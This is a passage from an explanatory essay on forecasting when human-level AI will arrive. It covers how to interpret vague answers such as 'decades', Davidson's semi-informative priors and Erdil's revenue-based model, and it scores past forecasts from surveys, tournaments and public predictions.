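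Suppose also that the director initially puts the chance of arrival within ten years at 25%. In 100 such situations, AI would arrive within ten years in 25, and the speaker would say "decades" in 20 of those. AI would take longer in the other 75, and the speaker would say "decades" in about 71 of those. So when the director hears "decades", the chance that AI will arrive within ten years is 20 in 91, or about 22%.

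The chance that AI will arrive within ten years was above the director's 20% threshold before the conversation and still is. Averaged over everything the speaker might say, the director can expect to learn about 0.03 bits of information about whether it will arrive by then. A speaker who always knew would provide 0.81 bits.

The director would learn more if the speaker didn't say "decades". That would happen in 5 of the 25 cases where AI is close and in about 4 of the 75 where it isn't, so the chance of arrival within ten years would rise to 57%.

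If ten speakers said "decades" and their errors were independent, the chance would fall from 25% to about 6%, and the director should hold back. If all ten had relied on the same article, the chance would fall only to about 22%.

A researcher could replace the invented rates with real ones. To replace the 80%, they would need a list of inventions and everything experts said about each in the ten years before it arrived, to count how often the answer was "decades". To replace the 95%, they would need the same for occasions when the wait turned out to be longer than ten years. They would have to choose the inventions without looking for memorable quotations, because the well-known stories all belong on the first list.

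The rates surely vary from speaker to speaker. If a forecaster said "decades" in 30% of the close cases and 90% of the others, hearing it would lower the director's estimate from 25% to 10%, low enough to cancel the preparations. The director therefore needs to know how well a speaker can tell close inventions from distant ones, and can't learn that from the word "decades".

### What a long median leaves open

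Even a speaker who gives a median date may leave a real chance of early arrival. Suppose human-level AI has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that it arrives within *t* years is

1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

| Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 29% | 58% |
| 50 years | 13% | 29% |
| 100 years | 7% | 16% |
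| 200 years | 3.4% | 8% |

Someone who says "centuries" and means a median of 200 years still gives human-level AI about a 3% chance of arriving in the next ten years. If preparing cost only $2 million, the director's threshold would be 2%, so even this speaker should advise the state to prepare.

The chance of arrival need not be constant from year to year. If human-level AI needs two discoveries, and work on the second can't begin until the first is made, early arrival is less likely. If each discovery has a constant chance and the median stays at 50 years, the chance of arrival within ten years drops from 13% to 4.5%. Speakers who believe that several steps remain can therefore consistently give a long median and a very small near-term chance. But they need to say so, because "fifty years" is compatible with both figures.

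The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that no single number can represent a forecast like this. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038, with about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years and a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than a century. (If the yearly chance of arrival were constant and the median were the same, there would be a one-in-ten chance of it taking more than 40 years.) In August 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought a longer wait more likely.

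Quoting only an early median leaves out just as much uncertainty. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five". He would rather a policymaker came away with "no idea when", followed by the range, although he admits that "no idea" understates what the forecaster knows.

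### Ignorance on two scales

The probability that a wide range gives to the next few years depends on how the speaker spreads probability across the range. Some people find a wide range reassuring in itself because they assume that the more years it covers, the less likely human-level AI is to arrive in the next few.

A speaker might be sure only that human-level AI will arrive within the next 1,000 years. If every year is equally likely, the first ten years get 1% of the probability. But the speaker could instead say that they don't know whether the wait will be years, decades or centuries, and give each the same chance. That spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, with a third each for 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, and 100 to 1,000 years. The median wait falls from 500 years to about 32.

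With a limit of 10,000 years, the even spread over years gives the first decade a probability of 0.1%, a tenth of what it gave before, while the spread over orders of magnitude still gives it 25%. The second spread is more sensitive to its starting point. If it starts at a tenth of a year, the range up to 1,000 years covers four orders of magnitude, and half of the probability falls within ten years.

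Both spreads imply stronger claims than they appear to. An even spread over 1,000 years makes the speaker 90% sure that human-level AI is more than a century away, which is a strong claim for someone who professes to know nothing. The other spread can make early arrival seem too likely. Someone who applied it afresh in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and every ten years until 2016 would have estimated a one-in-three chance of success within a decade all seven times. A better method would take the earlier failures into account.

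### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to build such a method for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only how much work and computing power had gone into AI research, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

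Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success and that, before the first attempt, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year after 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of success at some point in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was about 20%.

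The rule gives absurd results when applied to 1956, implying a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Counting each month as an attempt raises the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the world has changed. Davidson thinks the rule is still far too optimistic in 2020 because it leaves out the common-sense knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

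His remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year, 1/*N*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within *k* more years is

*k* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *k*)

Laplace's rule sets *N* to 2 and gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson's preferred *N* of 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

Choosing *N* is the difficult part. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies and scientific goals that took researchers a median of 75 years to achieve. Since such a list leaves out the failures, he cautiously assumed a 25% chance of success in the first century, which corresponds to an *N* of 300. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he considered them the least relevant comparison. The rarity of inventions that transform work implied a first-year chance below 1/130. He calls all of these arguments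 fairly weak and accepts any first-year chance from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

He also counted attempts by research effort and by computing power. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers counts as an attempt, and the chance by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. In another, each 1% increase in the most computing power ever used to develop an AI system counts as an attempt, and the chance is 15%. Both estimates are higher because he expected researchers and computing power to increase quickly. He then averaged the versions, using weights that he set by intuition and adjusted for how well each version had predicted the failures so far.

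| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

For the same 16 years, spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 years gives a 1.6% chance of AGI, and spreading it over orders of magnitude gives 40%. Davidson's central estimate of 8% lies between them. He rejects an even spread over years unless there is a date by which AGI will probably exist, because an arbitrary end date makes each year's chance arbitrary too.

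His central forecast also shows how misleading a long answer can be. It gives only a 20% chance by 2100, so someone who held it could honestly say "probably not this century". But that answer leaves out the forecast's 8% chance of arrival by the end of 2036.

According to Davidson, researchers' long failure to build AGI does not by itself show that AGI is far away. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, and needs a separate argument for that.

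Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method sympathetically but warns that it depends very heavily on which past projects Davidson chose for comparison. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the prior "useless", arguing that AI research never had a clear-cut first attempt whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate.

The commenter is right about the first attempt, but Davidson had anticipated the objection. He argues that we can read his curves directly as beliefs about how much time, research or computing power AGI will need, without referring to attempts. The mathematics still works under that reading, but the choice of 1/300 is as subjective as before.

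A greater weakness now is how little evidence the method uses. The version that counts calendar years treats everything that has happened in AI since 2020 as six more failures to build AGI. Updated to the end of 2026, it gives 10/379, or 2.6%, for the next ten years. Davidson thought in 2021 that his near-term figures were probably too high, because they ignored how far the systems of the time were from AGI. The updated figure is probably too low, because it ignores METR's task horizons and AI's recent proofs in mathematics. He meant his numbers as a starting point for people to adjust, and in 2026 adjusting for such evidence matters more than the number they start from.

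### A long answer that is informative

Davidson's method shows what someone might believe with very little evidence. A speaker who has more can give a long answer that tells the listener a great deal, as Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, did. In April 2025 his median for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it about a 30% chance within ten. (A constant yearly chance with that median would give 29%.)

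He began by estimating how much revenue the AI industry would have if it replaced all remote workers. Jobs that people can do from home paid about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. He scaled this up to the world, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere, and got roughly $20 trillion. He then asked when the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level.

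If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take seven or eight years, compared with some 250 years if revenue grew by the same dollar amount, about $80 billion, each year. Erdil thought the first too fast and the second far too slow. He assumed the growth rate would fall by around 30% with each doubling, which led him to about 20 years. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s and then grew at about a tenth of that pace.

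One precedent is a weak test of the model, and the 30% is a judgment, but a listener can see exactly where to disagree, and couldn't if Erdil had only said "decades". He also gave signs to watch for. He would be surprised if the industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years, and he expected no dramatic rise in revenue per chip until AI had automated much of the economy. He gave a 10% chance that within ten years AI software would improve ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. That would remove his main reason for expecting a long wait.

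Besides their median year of 2050 for AGI, LEAP's experts gave a forecast that people could check soon. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A listener who knew both forecasts and this result had a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though how far depends on how closely AGI is tied to progress in software.

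"Decades" can also hide a large change of mind. In the 2023 forum discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil's median for a similar event had halved by April 2025, but "decades away" would have described both estimates accurately. The opening part of his 2025 interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which gives no hint that he saw a substantial chance of AI automating all remote work within ten years.

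In April 2025, someone with Erdil's views could have replaced "decades away" with an answer like this:

> I expect that by about 2045 AI will be able to do every job that people now do remotely, and I give it a 30% chance by 2035. I'm extrapolating from the AI chip industry's revenue and assuming that its growth will slow. If that revenue is still doubling every year in 2029, I'll move my date to the early 2030s.

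The promise in the last sentence is invented, but the new date matches Erdil's calculation without the slowdown. The answer takes less than half a minute to say. A director who heard "decades away" might have left the budget unchanged, but if the program is for people with remote jobs, the full answer gives a 30% chance of needing it within ten years, above the 20% at which preparing is worthwhile.

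## How dated AI forecasts made since 2016 have fared

Most of the dates people have given for human-level AI since 2016 are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But many of the same people also predicted when AI would write a good school essay, win a mathematics contest or reach a certain test score, and many of those dates have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presents the first AI Impacts survey, notes that researchers expected AI to reach many of the milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable the researchers were.

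Accurate forecasts of AI milestones are only partial evidence that a forecaster is right about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups forecast AI's results for 2025 about equally well. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think they reveal little about HLMI. How much they reveal is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil.

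Reaching a milestone matters most when a forecaster chose a late date because AI had not yet reached it. AI's recent proofs should change the mind of someone who expected a long wait because machines were bad at original mathematics, but they matter much less if the reason was that robots have clumsy hands.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting dangers to humanity and trying to persuade one another. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, they last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

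One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Both groups had also forecast language models' scores on three standard tests. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes.

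| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but they didn't do well. On the Olympiad, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly, with penalties of 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters.

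The likelihood ratio in the experts' favor is 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7. A listener who had trusted the two groups' views of AI equally should now put about 79% on the experts' view. The right ratio for all four questions together is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65, the approximate product of the four ratios, because the outcomes aren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised all of the scores together.

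The tournament's climate questions show that the group expecting faster progress isn't always more accurate. Climate experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The AI experts also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth.

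Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so the results can't show whose view of the distant future is best.

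The tournament's forecasts of arrival dates can't be scored yet. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts for a single system that could pass a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to dates before 2035, so if such a system arrived in the next few years, their forecast would be much more wrong than the 2060 median suggests.

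### Task dates in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the same 32 tasks since 2016. In 2023, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what AI had done by then, using judges for the unclear cases. The last row of the table adds a result from 2026.

| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | When AI did it |
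|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

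By 2023, the 2016 researchers' forecasts had held up well. They were too early on six tasks and too late on six, and only the result for Angry Birds fell outside the range they were 90% sure of.

The 2022 researchers did far worse. AI had done nine of the tasks by the time Alexander checked, all of them earlier than the 2022 median, and the researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance by then. Some had been done before the survey, such as beating champions at poker, which the system Pluribus did in 2019 and the researchers expected in 2027. They may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done, but that can't explain their answers on the five tasks that ChatGPT managed three months after the survey closed. They had expected those to take four to ten years.

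The forecasters also did poorly at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. Their expected order, which began with Angry Birds, had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 dates were partly lucky. Researchers may choose a wait that sounds right for a medium-hard problem, such as six years, whatever year it is. If the task is then achieved in 2023, "six years" looks prescient as a 2016 answer and foolish as a 2022 one. Between the two surveys, the median date moved three years later, halfway between the six-year shift expected if researchers always gave the same wait and no shift if they kept to the same dates.

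The mathematics row makes the 2016 forecasts look worse than they did in 2023. AI reached that milestone about forty years before the researchers' date, a much larger error than any known when Alexander scored the forecasts. The date was also hard to reconcile with the same survey's HLMI forecast. The researchers expected machines to do every task by 2061 but to prove publishable theorems only in 2066, although proving theorems is one of those tasks.

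A newer survey also gave a date that was too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

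### LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026

LEAP's spring 2026 survey shows how quickly even a short-range forecast can become outdated. The experts' median forecast for the longest task horizon at 80% success by the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. By May 8, METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out. That exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

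METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success. In May, the leading model's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now about five hours, roughly one and a half times what the experts and superforecasters expected by the end of December. This estimate is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks.

The same panelists forecast when AI would reach eight hours at 80% success. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. If AI started at five hours and that length doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. The superforecasters were closer to that projected date than the experts, so their slow forecasts in 2022 didn't reflect a fixed habit.

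### Todd's comparison of the groups

In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI who has served on the LEAP panel since August 2025, compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company heads and himself. Some of his own predictions came from a March 2025 article that argued there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and others were formal answers to LEAP.

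| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (a programming test), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
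| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hundreds of original math problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% by the end of 2024, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI researchers underestimated it less. Company heads were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He says that someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

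That description is generous to the company heads, since 18 months is three times as long as six. If the same rule applied to longer forecasts, a leader's promise of AGI in two years would mean AGI in two to six years, a range that includes the dates given by many people who consider the leaders reckless. Nobody has tested whether the rule holds over longer periods.

He acknowledges two mistaken habits. In early 2025, nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the slower one, so he often forecast a figure halfway between them. AI stayed on the faster trend. He also thought of test scores as rising by a few points at a time, but if progress is multiplicative, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025. His worst forecast was a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of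 Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. The only forecast that might prove too high is that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

The comparison covers only eighteen months, and progress was unusually fast throughout. In such a period, whoever predicts the fastest progress will look best, whether or not they forecast well in general. Todd also chose which forecasts to include and graded his own. He didn't give every group the same questions or calculate a common score, and company heads mostly make their predictions in interviews, not surveys. His ranking of the groups is therefore more an informed judgment than a measurement.

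But other comparisons support part of it. Between 2021 and 2023 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast AI's test scores. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters hired through the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. But Metaculus has a weaker record on AI than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which its forecasts beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI.

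The *AI 2027* scenario is harder to judge because the result depends on how its predictions are averaged. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at 58% to 66% of the scenario's speed when they grouped the predictions by category. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, but its revenue forecast was much too low.

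Almost everyone, Todd included, was right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world. He says the people who made the first prediction have clearly been correct, but in November 2026 he was still asking where the growth and the job losses were. A good record on the first prediction is weak evidence about the second, and about any date for human-level AI that depends on economic change.

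### Deadlines that passed too soon

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", which set a deadline of 2021. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the forecast as missed because the number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage.

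The rise in jobs shows that Hinton's advice was bad, because students who followed it would have missed out on a profession that needed them. It doesn't directly test his forecast, which was about how well software would read scans. Software could outperform radiologists on scans while hospitals hired more of them for the rest of the job. Testing the forecast would require comparing radiologists and software on the same scans in 2021.

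Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", a deadline of the end of 2025. The ledger lists this as missed too. Because Musk said "probably", the miss doesn't prove he was badly calibrated. His Brier score is 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.81 if he meant 90%. He added that by 2029 AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined, which nobody can grade yet.

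By August 2026, five of the ledger's 12 forecasts had been settled. Only one was classed as a success, the Olympiad gold medal, on which Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano. The other two misses were Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

Four in five forecasts in the ledger missed, whereas Todd found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be too slow. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from which forecasts each chose. The ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, and bold claims with short deadlines are the most likely to fail early. Todd drew largely on surveys, in which ordinary panelists had to answer whatever the organizers asked. The ledger also records only whether a forecast came true on time, so one that comes true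 six months late counts the same as one that never does, while Todd gives company heads partial credit for being close.

Some of the most vocal skeptics have also been wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Todd reports that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Whether it has already arrived

Some researchers think AGI already exists. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 23 of 103 respondents (22.3%) said so. Even if they had been a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about plus or minus eight percentage points. Playtech reports that 5.9% of respondents, about six people, thought superintelligence already existed, and 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help.

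Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French news report, takes researchers' answers about AGI as a sign that they still disagree about its definition, although Cybernews had given them one. That definition requires a system to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some unlike those it was trained for, and researchers could interpret that differently. One might consider mathematics, programming and translation a wide enough range, while another might insist on tasks that take months, such as running a laboratory. They could then give opposite answers even if both knew exactly what current AI can do.

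This makes many old forecasts impossible to score. Suppose that in 2021 someone gave a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 without defining it. One of the 23 researchers who say AGI exists would give that forecast a Brier score of 0.01, while a researcher who expects AGI later would give it 0.81, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

The same problem affects claims about the singularity, the point at which technological change escapes human control or understanding. In 2026 both Altman and Musk suggested that it had arrived. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the company heads who say this has defined it. He tries several definitions, including growth beyond human control, people merging with AI through brain implants, and the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 description of a machine that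 far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Marcus argues that none of them has been met, but someone who never chose a definition can always reply that they meant something else.

Tournament organizers partly solve this problem by naming a judge in advance. LEAP relies on a vote of its own panel. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Answers to that question can be scored, but they are partly forecasts about Bostrom, who might be slow to decide or might apply a standard nobody expected.

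The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that changes the world just as deeply. If both questions were about the same event, the later date should have the higher probability. The difference may be partly because more superforecasters answered the second question and they had no incentive to answer it carefully. They may also have expected Bostrom to accept something well short of full replacement as AGI.

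The first deadline for the Bostrom question is 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. If he does, the logarithmic penalty will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.
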